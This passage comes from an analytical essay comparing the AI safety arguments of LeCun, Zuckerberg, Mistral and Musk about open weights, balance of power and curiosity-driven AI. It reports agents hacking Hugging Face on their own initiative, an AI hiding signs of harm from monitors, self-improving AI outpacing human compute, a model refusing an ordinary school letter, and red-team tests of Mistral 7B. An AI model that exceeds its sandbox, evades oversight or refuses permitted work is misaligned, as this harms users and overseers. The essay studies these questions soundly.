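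Their criticism of his predictions was better supported. LeCun had said in 2023 that systems like current chatbots, whose answers nobody can directly constrain, were "not the type of system that we are going to give agency to", and that companies would not connect them to the internet to do whatever they want. Yudkowsky and Soares agreed that giving such systems agency would be crazy, but they pointed to cases where it had happened. Someone had connected an AI called Truth Terminal to the internet and let it post on Twitter as it wished, and by 2025 many companies were promoting agents. LeCun's reasons for expecting a future kind of AI to be safe therefore do not apply to the kind that people now use. They also did not apply to Llama, which was an ordinary language model with safety fine-tuning.

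### LeCun since leaving Meta

LeCun announced in late 2025 that he was leaving Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which was seeking a valuation of about $3.5 billion before its launch (Smith, 2025). AMI Labs works on world models and lists "controllable and safe" among the properties it wants its systems to have. The company is therefore a test of his proposal, though a safe design there would not make other companies' language models safer.

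In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google executive, LeCun said he had no doubt that machines would one day match humans in every domain. He still expected people to stay in charge, as a professor directs students who may be cleverer than the professor. He accepted that a laboratory might publish less for safety or geopolitical reasons, but warned that secrecy slows research and lets researchers fool themselves, because no outsider checks their results.

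The year's events have not changed LeCun's mind. When the United States blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models in June, he compared the ban to banning the printing press, according to Kitson (2026), in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the leaky sandboxes, the closed-off computing environments that should have contained them.

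LeCun may well be right that better engineering would have prevented the incident. But people who worry about alignment have long described this kind of failure, in which an agent does what its operators asked by means they never intended, so his explanation supports their concern more than it refutes it. The remedy also depends on who runs the model. OpenAI can repair its own sandboxes, but the maker of an open-weight model can't control what sandbox other people use, or whether they use one.

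In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and opposed slowing development, as 박 reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026). He said that current AI mostly reproduces what humans already know, except in mathematics and software. Those exceptions are a large change from 2024, when he said that language models "can't really reason". He also said that developers can fine-tune language models to withhold dangerous answers. He had wanted to replace that method, and others can undo it once they have the weights. In November he was still accusing Amodei of exaggerating the dangers to get open models banned; Anthropic says it never sought a ban, according to Faisal in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (2026).

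### The 2024 essay: two kinds of harm

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights and performed nearly as well as the best closed models. The same day, Zuckerberg argued in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* that open-source AI "will be safer than the alternatives". His argument did not rely on LeCun's theory of intelligence. He also gave commercial reasons, mainly that Meta did not want to depend on a rival's closed system and did not make its money by selling access to models.

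Zuckerberg divided the dangers into unintentional and intentional harm. Unintentional harm is harm that the people running an AI did not want, such as bad health advice. It also includes loss of control, in which an AI copies itself or pursues a goal so hard that humanity suffers. Zuckerberg thought most fears about AI fell into this category. He argued that scrutiny would make open models safer. Anyone can test them, and open-source software has historically been more secure because many people look for its faults. Developers can also add safety tools such as Llama Guard, a separate model that screens Llama's inputs and outputs.

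The comparison with software holds for finding faults, since many outsiders do find more than a few employees, but it is weaker for fixing them. When someone finds a hole in an open-source program, a programmer can usually identify and correct the lines that cause it, and users install the new version. A tester may learn that a language model gives dangerous medical advice without learning which of its 405 billion weights are responsible. Meta can train a better model, but nobody has to switch to it. Scrutiny also works best on faults that show up early and do limited damage. It would help little against the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares worry about, one that behaves well until it is hard to stop.

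On intentional harm, Zuckerberg first argued that models learn from information already on the internet, so the question should be whether a model helps someone do more harm than they could with what they can quickly find on Google. Researchers call the difference *marginal risk*, and it has to be measured by experiment. The principle is sensible, because a release that adds no danger should not count as dangerous. But marginal risk can grow as models improve. Zuckerberg accepted that individuals might one day use AI to devise "entirely new harms" from public information, which a search engine cannot do for them.

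At that point, he wrote, "the balance of power will be critical to AI safety". If everyone has models of a similar generation, whoever has more computing power can get more out of them. A criminal might run ten copies of a model to look for holes in a bank's software, but the bank and its government could run ten thousand copies to find and close those holes first. Zuckerberg said Meta protected its social networks this way, with large AI systems catching attackers who used smaller ones.

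This argument depends on inequality, though it can easily be read as one for equality. Open weights give everyone the same models, which leaves the advantage with governments and big institutions because they own more computers. Zuckerberg relied on the well-behaved having greater resources, whereas Altman in 2015 had relied on good people outnumbering bad ones. Zuckerberg's mechanism is more concrete, but it assumes that more computing power is what a defender needs. Whether that would be enough against, say, a pathogen has to be judged from the evidence on attack and defence. The mechanism also offers no protection when the large actor is the one doing harm.

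Zuckerberg treated hostile states separately because a state such as China has vast resources. To those who wanted American companies to close their models to keep them from China, he replied that this would fail, because China is good at espionage and a model fits on a thumb drive. The largest Llama 3.1 model takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which does fit on the largest thumb drives. He argued that closing models would therefore mainly deprive universities, start-ups and small businesses, and would slow American research.

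The conclusion follows if theft is as easy as he said. He admitted that most technology companies were far from making it difficult, but they could improve their security. An intelligence service may be able to steal a model, but most criminals could not, and publication would make it available to them too. The argument about China therefore gives little support to releasing a model whose main danger comes from individuals.

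### Personal superintelligence

A year later, in a short note titled *Personal Superintelligence* (30 July 2025), Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had seen glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He said others in the industry wanted to direct it centrally toward automating all valuable work, leaving humanity to live on handouts from its output, whereas Meta wanted everyone to have a personal superintelligence that helps them pursue their own aims.

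The note's two sentences on safety said that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". This looked like a retreat, because the 2024 essay had contained no such reservation. But it was consistent with what Zuckerberg had told the senators in September 2023. He had said that he would reconsider as superintelligence approached, and he now believed that it was approaching. The note did not explain why the earlier argument would stop working. If scrutiny and a balance of power make open models safer than closed ones, it is not obvious why this would not also be true of stronger models, unless the argument had always depended on models being fairly weak.

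### The 2026 essay and its thought experiments

Zuckerberg gave a fuller answer on 10 August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He expected people to be using "superintelligence beyond human capacity" within a few years. One section's title includes "Addressing Existential Risk", and he listed the possibility that humanity might lose control of AI among the dangers. Meta's leadership had thus accepted two ideas that LeCun had spent years ridiculing.

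Zuckerberg was surprised that many AI developers' talk was "so filled with doom". He could not understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would hurry to build it. He objected even more to the remedy he heard from them, that only a few careful institutions should hold AI because it is too dangerous for anyone else. He wrote that people have often hoped an absolute power would look after them if it were enlightened enough, and that history does not support this hope. He instead proposed the balance of power as "the foundation of safety" and explained it with thought experiments.

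In one thought experiment, a single person has a superintelligent lawyer and wins in court even when they are wrong, which makes society worse off. Once everyone has such a lawyer, neither side can win by having a better one, so the merits decide the case. Justice then becomes fairer than it is today, when the richer party can often afford the better lawyer.

In another, one person has a superintelligence that excels at cybersecurity and can use it to break into almost any system. If everyone has one, people use them to find and repair weaknesses everywhere, and all systems become more secure than they are now.

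Both examples show that one person with a monopoly is dangerous. The trial supports the claim that wide access restores the balance better than the cyberattack does. A trial has a judge, fixed rules and two sides arguing about the same question, so equal skill on both sides cancels out. A cyberattack has no judge, and the attacker needs only one hole in one system, while the defenders have to close all of them and get every hospital and water company to install the repairs. Equal tools might favour either side, depending on how fast repairs spread.

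Zuckerberg seems to have seen the difficulty, because he did not rely on equal access in the near term. He proposed that leading laboratories give the government *checkpoints*, unfinished versions of a model saved during training, along with engineers to help it secure critical systems before the public gets the finished model. He also wrote that defenders would have more computing power and sometimes more advanced models. In the long run, he expected AI to write most of the world's code in a form that people can verify as secure. He cited Hugging Face too, but in favour of openness, saying that companies dealing with that kind of incident had used widely available open models to patch their weaknesses.

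He was more hesitant about biological and chemical weapons, and said there was little precedent to go on. Bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cybercrime. He wanted governments to control physical materials, which he thought easier than controlling knowledge, and to approve new treatments faster. If harmful examples began to appear, he said, "we should adjust our strategy". That is a reasonable policy for a model that Meta runs on its own computers, but it comes too late for published weights, which Meta cannot recall.

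### One benevolent AI, or one for each person

Zuckerberg thought the usual idea of alignment was "fundamentally flawed". He described it as the hope that, with enough time, people can perfect the technology and produce a single benevolent superintelligence. He argued that no such system can exist because people have different values and opposing interests. Any single system would have to put some values above others, so it could not be benevolent to everyone.

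The premises are plausible, but the conclusion depends on a demanding idea of benevolence. A good judge disappoints one party in every case and can still be fair to both. A single superintelligence might likewise keep the peace and leave people to run their own lives, which is roughly what Zuckerberg asks of a liberal state. His stronger point is that somebody would have to choose the superintelligence's rules, and everyone else would have no recourse if those rules were bad. Bostrom called this the political problem. It is separate from the control problem, because an AI that ignores its makers' intentions is dangerous however many people they meant it to serve.

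Zuckerberg replaced the usual idea of alignment with making sure that agents "share a person's goals and values, not our company's". As a counterexample, he cited a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. The agent would work for its user within "important legal and safety boundaries", which Meta or a legislature would still have to draw. Meta would also offer a fully private mode in which even the company could not see what the agent was doing. This would protect dissidents, but it would make it harder for Meta to help the police identify people who misuse its systems, something he wanted laboratories to do.

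His reason for thinking this kind of alignment will get solved is that people will not hand sensitive tasks to an agent they distrust. If billions of people are using personal agents and watching them closely, he argued, "then we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". Market pressure does give companies a strong motive to fix faults that users notice. But widespread use shows that people trust the agents, and that trust could be misplaced. Users would have little chance of noticing an agent that quietly steered them toward what suited its maker, or one that would behave differently when it had more power.

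Wide distribution in this essay mostly means access to a service. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and sell extra computing power through an auction, which Zuckerberg said would guarantee the lowest price and direct capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable". An auction lets people with more money direct more of the intelligence, so a balance that favours individuals would still favour some far more than others. Zuckerberg called open source an important force against centralisation and promised to resume releasing "some" open models. But someone who uses a free agent on Meta's computers depends on Meta in a way that someone with downloaded weights does not. He also wrote that he should not be the sole decision-maker, and that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and check each release against them.

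### When AI improves itself

The hardest case for a balance of power is *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI makes itself better and uses its new ability to improve itself further. As Zuckerberg described the problem, once this is possible, any laboratory that does not let its AI spend substantial computing power on improving itself will fall behind. But such an AI might find ways to get a hundred times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. It could then become more powerful than everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computers, and so become the single superintelligence that he wanted to prevent.

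Suppose the AI has a share *f* of the world's computing power and uses it *m* times as efficiently as everybody else. Its effective computing power exceeds everybody else's combined when *fm* is greater than 1 − *f*, or equivalently when *f* is greater than 1/(1 + *m*). If *m* is 100, a share of just under one per cent is enough.

Zuckerberg considered that several laboratories might reach this stage together and that their AIs might check one another, but he did not want to rely on the benevolence of AIs that no person directs. His main answer was to divide up the computing power. He said Meta, other laboratories and the companies that rent out data centres should build enough that the share they use for self-improvement keeps them competitive while "the significant majority" serves people's own goals.

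That division works only if the improvements reach everyone quickly. If people's agents get 90% of the computing power, a self-improving AI gets 10%, and both are equally efficient, people hold 90% of the effective intelligence. If the AI becomes a hundred times as efficient before the agents receive the improvement, its share rises to about 92% and theirs falls to about 8%. Zuckerberg wrote elsewhere in the essay that companies copy one another's innovations within months. That is fast in ordinary competition but might be slow compared with an AI that keeps improving, so his plan is safest if there is no hard takeoff.

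Zuckerberg also conceded that an AI engaged in recursive self-improvement is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals", whereas LeCun had offered the reassurance that people set an AI's goals. Zuckerberg wrote that this is not inherently harmful, even if many people do not share those goals, as long as people keep most of the power. He wrote that laboratories should monitor such an AI's goals and how well they can control it, and should "coordinate and adjust" at any sign of harmful behaviour. He did not say what they would do if the AI hid the signs, or if one laboratory refused to slow down while the others adjusted.

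## Mistral's case: decentralised control and rules for uses, not models

In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg tried to explain how a world full of superintelligences could stay safe. Mistral's founders saw no need for such an explanation because they regarded a language model as a tool, and thought that whoever uses a tool should answer for what it does. They worried instead that everyone would have to get the tool from the same few American companies.

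### The pitch to investors

That worry runs through Mistral AI's *Mistral.AI Strategic Memo*, which the founders used to raise their first €105 million. Smith and Lewin (2023) reported on the memo that June in *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral*. The founders warned that an oligopoly was forming, led by OpenAI, and they treated secrecy as a safety problem. They argued that outsiders cannot inspect a secret model to make sure its outputs are safe, so businesses cannot use it where a mistake would be dangerous. They also argued that if a model has learned sensitive material from undisclosed data, a filter offers only a "slim and breakable guarantee" that the model will not reproduce it.

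Access to the weights does allow more thorough testing, though it provides no guarantee either.

The founders called safety one of the company's "North stars". They said they would release models in stages, have a red team look for bad behaviour before each release, and make sure people could use the models only for purposes that fitted Mistral's values. In the same memo they promised to publish models under a permissive open-source licence and to reserve the strongest ones for customers who negotiated access. A permissive licence lets people use a model for almost anything, so Mistral could keep its promise about values only for models it did not publish.

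### A download link and 178 questions

In late September 2023 Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, by posting a magnet link on Twitter without explanation. A magnet link lets people download a file in pieces from anyone who already has it, so there was no central copy that anyone could delete. The model's licence, Apache 2.0, allowed people to use it without restrictions.

Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) called open models "precious safeguards against the misuse of generative AI", because public institutions and companies could audit them for flaws and detect bad uses. The company also hoped to build an alternative to the "emerging AI oligopoly", and wanted developers to set their own guardrails and editorial tone, free of a supplier's biases.

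Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, soon compiled 178 questions with the model's answers, and journalists also tested the model for 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*. The model readily discussed the benefits of ethnic cleansing and gave instructions for suicide and for killing one's wife. It refused some requests, recommending a therapist when asked how to beat one's wife, but it explained in seven steps how to attack a woman in the street. These inconsistent refusals look more like a result of training than a policy.

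Röttger's main complaint was that Mistral had not mentioned safety. He said the company had either run no safety tests or decided not to publish them, and that a well-funded company that meant to share an unmoderated model should have been open about that from the start. After he posted his results, Mistral added a note to its release page, in which it described the chat version of the model as a quick demonstration without "any moderation mechanism" and invited the community to help work out guardrails.

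The test measured what the model would say, not its marginal risk, although 404 Media pointed out that Google answered the question about killing one's wife with a link to a domestic violence hotline. In line with Mistral's claim about audits, an outsider found a serious fault within days. But he found it by asking questions, which testers can also do with a closed model, and his finding led to a change on a web page but did not affect the copies people had already downloaded.

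### Programming languages and engines

A week later, Mensch told Sifted that the release "was not a mistake" and compared Mistral's models to a programming language, which people can use to write both useful software and malware. He repeated the comparison in November, in a statement on European law that Willison (2023) reproduced. Mensch argued that nobody regulates the C language just because criminals write malware in it. Governments ban the malware and strengthen the networks, and he said they should treat language models the same way.

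The best reason to agree with him is that the right answer to a question depends on who is asking. A poison helpline needs a model that will discuss lethal doses frankly, while a homework app for ten-year-olds does not. The company that trains the model cannot know which products will use it, so any fixed set of refusals will be wrong for somebody. The people who build the helpline know their users and can set the limits.

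However, the helpline and the homework app both have builders who want them to be safe. Someone who wants to poison a relative can download the model and run it at home, with no application maker in between. The law can punish the poisoner, as it punishes people who write malware, but only after the harm is done.

The comparison with C also leaves out the skill a user needs. A programming language does not teach anyone to write malware, whereas a model can supply some of the missing skill. Mensch accepted that models work at a higher level of abstraction than C, but said that nothing in their behaviour justified changing the law. That may have been true of Mistral 7B, but models differ in how much skill they supply, and his analogy implies that no model would ever need rules of its own, however capable it became.

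He also compared models to engines, saying "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage". But the European Union sets emission limits that engines for diggers and similar machines must meet before manufacturers can sell them, because an engine's design largely determines its exhaust wherever it ends up. Similarly, a model's maker decides what goes into its training, and a deployer may find the results hard to undo.

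### The fight over the AI Act

The statement was part of a campaign. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, was based on how AI is used, with the strictest duties for risky uses such as screening job applicants. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add obligations for the makers of general-purpose models, however the models were used. Mistral wanted the law to keep regulating uses. On 10 November negotiations stalled because France, Germany and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for such models, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). Mensch's statement came six days later. Two days after that, the three governments proposed a code of conduct in place of binding rules, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

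The deal that followed in December dropped most of what Parliament had wanted, including checks on fundamental rights, but kept some transparency duties. Heavier duties apply only to models trained with more computing power than a set threshold. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against business lobbying, noted that GPT-4 was then the only model above that threshold.

The limit is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so a model with seven billion weights would reach the limit only after about 240 trillion tokens. That is 24 times the amount of training text LeCun gave for a large model. The Act also exempts makers of open-source models below the limit from some of the paperwork. Mistral had lost on the principle, since the Act does regulate models apart from their uses, but it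 imposed few requirements on the kind of model Mistral had published.

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Mistral, the German start-up Aleph Alpha and the big technology companies had captured the policy-making process. Its account centres on Cédric O, a member of Mistral's founding team and a former French minister for digital affairs. In 2022, while a minister, he had said "we need more regulation". A year later he helped start an open letter in which 150 companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. According to the group, France's transparency authority had forbidden him to lobby his former colleagues in government. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, and Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft.

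Mensch described the same events as self-defence. He told the investor Elad Gil, in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, that a big movement against open-source AI had arisen in October 2023 and that Mistral "had to speak up". He told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable". Mistral clearly had unusual access for a company with 22 employees. Its effect on the outcome is harder to judge, because France and Germany each had a national champion to protect and might have resisted the rules anyway.

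Mistral has continued to oppose parts of the AI Act, though it has also signed voluntary safety commitments. It joined a call for a two-year pause of the Act, according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). In May 2026 Mensch told French deputies that five of his employees worked on compliance. He said that Mistral could afford them but that the prospect would deter someone starting a company, and that regulation favours big companies more in technology than in other sectors. This argument links his dislike of rules to his fear of oligopoly. It is a fair objection to the Act's general paperwork but a weaker one to its heaviest duties, which fall only on companies that can pay for enormous training runs.

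### "A very religious fascination"

In a TIME profile, Mensch said flatly, "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models," and that he saw only benefits (Henshall, 2024). This goes further than his analogy between models and programming languages, since he had said that people use programming languages to make malware.

He had been more careful with Gil that spring. He called deepfakes and imitation voices "very concerning" and said that Mistral had avoided them by keeping to text, which he thought never enables very harmful behaviour. He argued that misinformation is limited by how hard it is to spread, so using AI to write more of it changes little. He thought that the fear of AI-designed bioweapons lacked evidence, and that existential risk was "ill defined" and had little science behind it. He wanted people to work on controlling what models say and measuring their biases.

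The claim about text has held up poorly, because computer code is text, and by May 2026 Mensch was telling the deputies that Mistral's own models could find security holes in software. The reasoning about misinformation has held up better, but it is less reassuring when AI agents can also run the accounts that spread misinformation.

Mensch came closer to ridiculing the idea of superintelligence. Hogg (2025), in *Mistral boss says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI outsmarting humans*, reported that he told the *New York Times* in 2024 that the fascination with AI that outsmarts humans was "very religious". "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God," he said, adding that as a strong atheist he did not believe in it. Whether a machine can match people at every task is an engineering question, though, and an atheist can think it possible, even if some people in the industry do talk about AGI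 in religious terms. Mensch himself expected AI to change work so fast that people would need to retrain within about two years.

In May 2026 Mistral announced that it was now working towards AGI. According to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026), Mensch still found "absolutely no sense" in the idea that AGI might run amok, because "we always deploy models and systems in environments where we can unplug them". That reassurance covers the systems Mistral runs or installs. Once Mistral has published a model's weights, no one can unplug every copy, because each user controls their own.

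The Hugging Face hack that July, and the similar behaviour that Anthropic then disclosed in its own models, did not alarm Mensch either. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reported him as saying that the American safety debate had been a cover for his rivals' negligence, and that Mistral would not slow down. In October he still played down apocalyptic risks and predicted that Mistral would catch up with the Americans within months, according to *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (Journal du Net, 2026).

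Negligence may well be the cause of these incidents, and LeCun had also blamed insecure sandboxes. According to WIRED, Mistral presented itself as the solution to such incidents, with models that cannot avoid scrutiny. But publishing the weights would not have made a sandbox more secure.

### From openness to sovereignty

Mistral had always also argued that depending on American suppliers was dangerous in itself, and by 2025 this had become its main argument. Mensch warned in London that year about American companies "having the keys" to their models. In November Mistral and 43 other signatories asked European lawmakers to put openness at the core of their digital strategy, partly for the sake of independence (MLex's *Mozilla, Mistral AI, others say openness should be core* (2025)). When Mensch called open source a "safer bet" for India in February 2026, he was talking about countries that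 want to build AI on local infrastructure (PYMNTS's *Mistral CEO Bets on Open-Source and Local AI*).

He set out the argument most fully under oath on 12 May 2026, before a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. He described giving models away as a way to decentralise the market and displace established companies (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026)). He also said that anyone who puts AI into essential services must make sure nobody can cut off access, and that this mattered most for defence. At a conference in July, he compared AI to energy, saying that a state wants a secure, affordable and sustainable supply (RAISE Summit's *Who Controls AI?* (2026)). He said a country may import some of its AI but should also export some, to have leverage over its suppliers.

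Mensch's case soon grew stronger when the United States barred foreign use of two Anthropic models in June and Anthropic withdrew them worldwide. Until then, being cut off had been only a hypothetical danger for most European customers. Mensch wrote that Mistral existed to keep AI "outside of centralized control exercised by states or corporations", as quoted in The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals*.

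#### Mythos and the army's code

The deputies had also asked Mensch about Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding and exploiting security holes. He accused an American competitor of "fear marketing". He said such abilities had been growing predictably for six months at every company, and that Mistral's models could find all the vulnerabilities that people credited Mythos with finding. But he also considered it unthinkable to let Mythos scan the French army's code, because the resulting dependence would be almost impossible to reverse.

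Whoever scans an army's software learns where it is weak, so the second point is serious. But refusing the scan is also risky, because if Mythos can find holes that French tools miss, a hostile state with a similar model might find them too. In a question published by the Assemblée nationale, a French deputy weighed the risk of handing a country's vulnerabilities to a foreign company against the protection citizens would gain if someone found the flaws before attackers did.

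Much therefore depends on whether Mistral's models are as good as Mensch said. He cited no test, and known vulnerabilities are easier to find than unknown ones. Open weights have a clear advantage here, whoever made them, because the code never has to leave the army's own computers.

Mensch took the same view of weapons as he had of chatbots in 2023. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he told AFP. Anthropic, by contrast, had tried to stop the American government from using its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Mensch argued that an elected government has the legitimacy to decide such things and a company does not, and that Mistral's role is to explain how reliable its tools are and to choose whom it works with. Mistral can make that choice for the systems it sells, but gave it up for Mistral 7B, which any army may download.

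### Is sovereignty a safety claim?

Computer security specialists would readily say yes, because they count availability as part of security, alongside secrecy and protection from tampering. If a hospital sorts its emergency patients with a model that a foreign government can switch off overnight, a shutdown could hurt those patients as badly as a wrong answer would. Mensch also saw a larger danger. He told students at École polytechnique that if two entities owned the portals through which people get their information, they would have a power over thought that is incompatible with democracy. This is close to Altman's fear, in 2015, of a single owner.

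The strongest objection to the sovereignty argument is that control over who can switch a model off doesn't determine how the model behaves. The Next Web cited a study in which Estonian researchers found that open-weight models were the weakest at filtering out Russian disinformation. Mistral's best model ranked about 47th of 60. In 2023 Mistral had called open models the "strongest bet" for detecting misinformation. Detecting false claims in other people's text is a different task from not repeating them, but a government that adopts a model for its civil service to gain independence will care about both.

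The sovereignty argument also supports openness less than Mistral's earlier argument did. A closed model run by a French company on French computers would protect France from an American cut-off. So would a Chinese open-weight model that France had already downloaded, at least for a while. The supplier could still withhold the next version, so Mensch wants Europe to have its own laboratories and data centres as well as open weights. His remedy for concentrated power now includes a strong European company with close ties to governments and armies.

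The claim about dependence is sound, and the events of June 2026 made it hard to dismiss, but it does not answer the guarded labs' objections about misuse and loss of control. Mensch told WIRED that customers want an AI supply set up so that "nobody can turn you off". That protects a hospital or an army, but it would also be the main obstacle to stopping a model that turned out to be dangerous. The sovereignty argument therefore still relies on his belief that published models will not be that dangerous.

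## xAI's case: an AI that wants to understand the universe

In February 2026 Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he did not think humans would be in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. Mensch, by contrast, saw no sense in fearing a runaway AI, because people can unplug the machines. If Musk is right, the choice between publishing a model and keeping it closed matters less than the goals the model ends up with. Since 2023 he has proposed that its goal should be to understand the universe.

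### From TruthGPT to xAI

Musk posted "What we need is TruthGPT" in February 2023, according to gHacks' *Elon Musk's latest project*. He explained the idea in a television interview with Tucker Carlson that April. Fox News quoted him as planning "a maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe". He thought this "might be the best path to safety", because an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate humans, since they are an interesting part of it. TechCentral reported that he also accused OpenAI of "training the AI to lie" and said he would try to create "a third option".

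xAI launched on 12 July. Musk discussed it that evening with two members of Congress, and two days later he and his team took questions for about 90 minutes in an audio chat on Twitter. Most of the argument comes from those two conversations. In the second, according to the transcript on Readwise, someone brought up the complaint that xAI's mission was vague. Musk answered that understanding the universe is the entire purpose of physics, and that one could also put the mission as "what the hell is really going on".

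### How curiosity is supposed to protect people

Musk never set the argument out formally, but it has roughly these steps:

1. Someone will build superintelligence, and people will not be able to control it in the long run.
2. Its makers can still shape what it wants, and can make it want to understand the universe.
3. An AI that wants this will find humanity interesting.
4. It will preserve what it finds interesting.
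5. It is therefore unlikely to destroy humanity.

Musk defended the first step mainly by comparing the amounts of human and AI intelligence. He told Patel that AI might exceed the sum of all human intelligence in five or six years, and that if the trend continued, humans would at some point have less than 1% of the total. He thought it foolish to assume that anyone could keep control of intelligence a million times greater than humanity's. He assumes that nobody can build lasting obedience into AI beforehand, though much of the guarded labs' alignment work is an attempt to do so.

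The second step needs a reliable way to give an AI a chosen motive that persists as the AI becomes far more capable. At the launch Musk talked about "growing" an AI with the right ambition and minimising the error between what it thinks is true and what is true. A colleague said that xAI would start with mathematics, where a computer can check proofs, and then try to extend the method to fuzzier subjects. That is a sensible plan for making a model more accurate, but it does not explain how to make a model curious.

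For the third step, Musk compared humanity with the rest of the solar system. Although he is very enthusiastic about Mars, he said it is much less interesting than an Earth with humans on it, and that all the planets, moons and asteroids combined are probably less interesting than humanity. Most people would agree, but the argument works only if a superintelligence does too, so its sense of what is interesting has to resemble a human one.

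The fourth step requires the AI to learn more from living people than from anything else it could do with the same resources, and to stay interested in them. According to UnHerd (2023), Musk argued by analogy in the Carlson interview that humans could wipe out chimpanzees but choose not to. The blogger Scott Alexander, who had criticized OpenAI in 2015, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely ends well for the flies.

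Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that people will probably survive. It leaves open how well they will live or how much they will decide for themselves, since chimpanzees also survive, partly in reserves that humans planned for them.

### Whose morality?

The guarded labs train their models to follow rules about what is right and wrong. According to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*, one of the two reasons Musk gave members of Congress for preferring curiosity to such rules was that anyone who programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality to use.

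Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to seek help to die. A Catholic bishop and a Dutch doctor might give opposite answers, and a company that trains the model to give either one has taken a side. Training the model to refuse also takes a side, though less visibly. Musk suggested at the launch that an AI could answer subjective questions conditionally, saying what follows from each belief. That would work quite well for the patient, but it helps less when an AI is in charge of decisions, because it has to act one way or another.

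Zuckerberg worried about the same problem in 2026, and wanted each agent to take its values from its user. Musk hoped to avoid the choice by giving the AI an aim that isn't tied to any particular morality. But someone still has to decide that a superintelligence should care more about understanding than about, say, kindness, and at xAI Musk made that decision. When a participant asked whether the public should have a say, he replied that any verified human should be allowed to vote on xAI's future if they wanted to, perhaps for ten dollars. He called this the best idea he had at the time.

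### The Waluigi problem

His other reason was that a programmed morality might turn into its opposite. He named the problem after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games. "If you make Luigi, you risk creating Waluigi at the same time," he said at the launch, according to Hawley's *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe’s Biggest Mysteries*.

In a simplified example, an AI gives every possible action a moral score *m* between −1 and 1 and takes the highest-scoring one. If a fault or a clever user makes it maximise −*m* instead, it will take the worst action it can find, and the better it understands morality, the worse that action will be. Real language models do not keep a single score like this, but in the version of the theory that Astral Codex Ten described, training teaches the model a direction that a small disturbance can reverse.

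Musk said that an AI that sticks to "hardcore reality" cannot be inverted in this way, because physics has no opposite for it to adopt. This is convincing about the AI's own beliefs, since a rocket designed on inverted physics will not fly. It is less convincing about what the AI tells people, because knowing the right answer makes it easier to give a wrong one deliberately.

### Teaching an AI to lie

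Musk also argued that dishonesty is dangerous in itself. His example, in 2023 and again in 2026, was HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. As he told the story, HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and orders not to let them know about it, and decides that it can obey both by delivering them dead. He concluded that nobody should force an AI to lie. He thought chatbot makers were doing so by training their chatbots to be politically correct, and therefore to say things the chatbots do not believe.

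The example is fictional, and it is at least as much about contradictory orders as about lying. A chatbot that gives an evasive answer about immigration has not been given orders it can satisfy only by killing someone. The general worry is more reasonable than the example. If training rewards a model for saying what pleases people when it has better information, the model may learn to deceive them. Many alignment researchers who do not share Musk's politics are concerned about this.

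Musk's argument also assumes that what a model "really believes" is worth hearing. He acknowledged the difficulty at the launch, saying that truth is not a popularity contest and that a model trained on the writing of an age when almost everyone thought the sun went round the Earth would have said so too. Such a model would be honest but wrong, so letting an AI say what it believes does not make its answers true unless something else makes its beliefs accurate.

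### "If I could press pause"

Unlike Mensch, and unlike LeCun in 2023, Musk has consistently said that AI could end civilisation, but his actions have been harder to interpret. He incorporated X.AI on 9 March 2023, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023), and later that month he signed the open letter calling for a pause. In June he admitted that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to the pause, according to Mollman's *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (2023).

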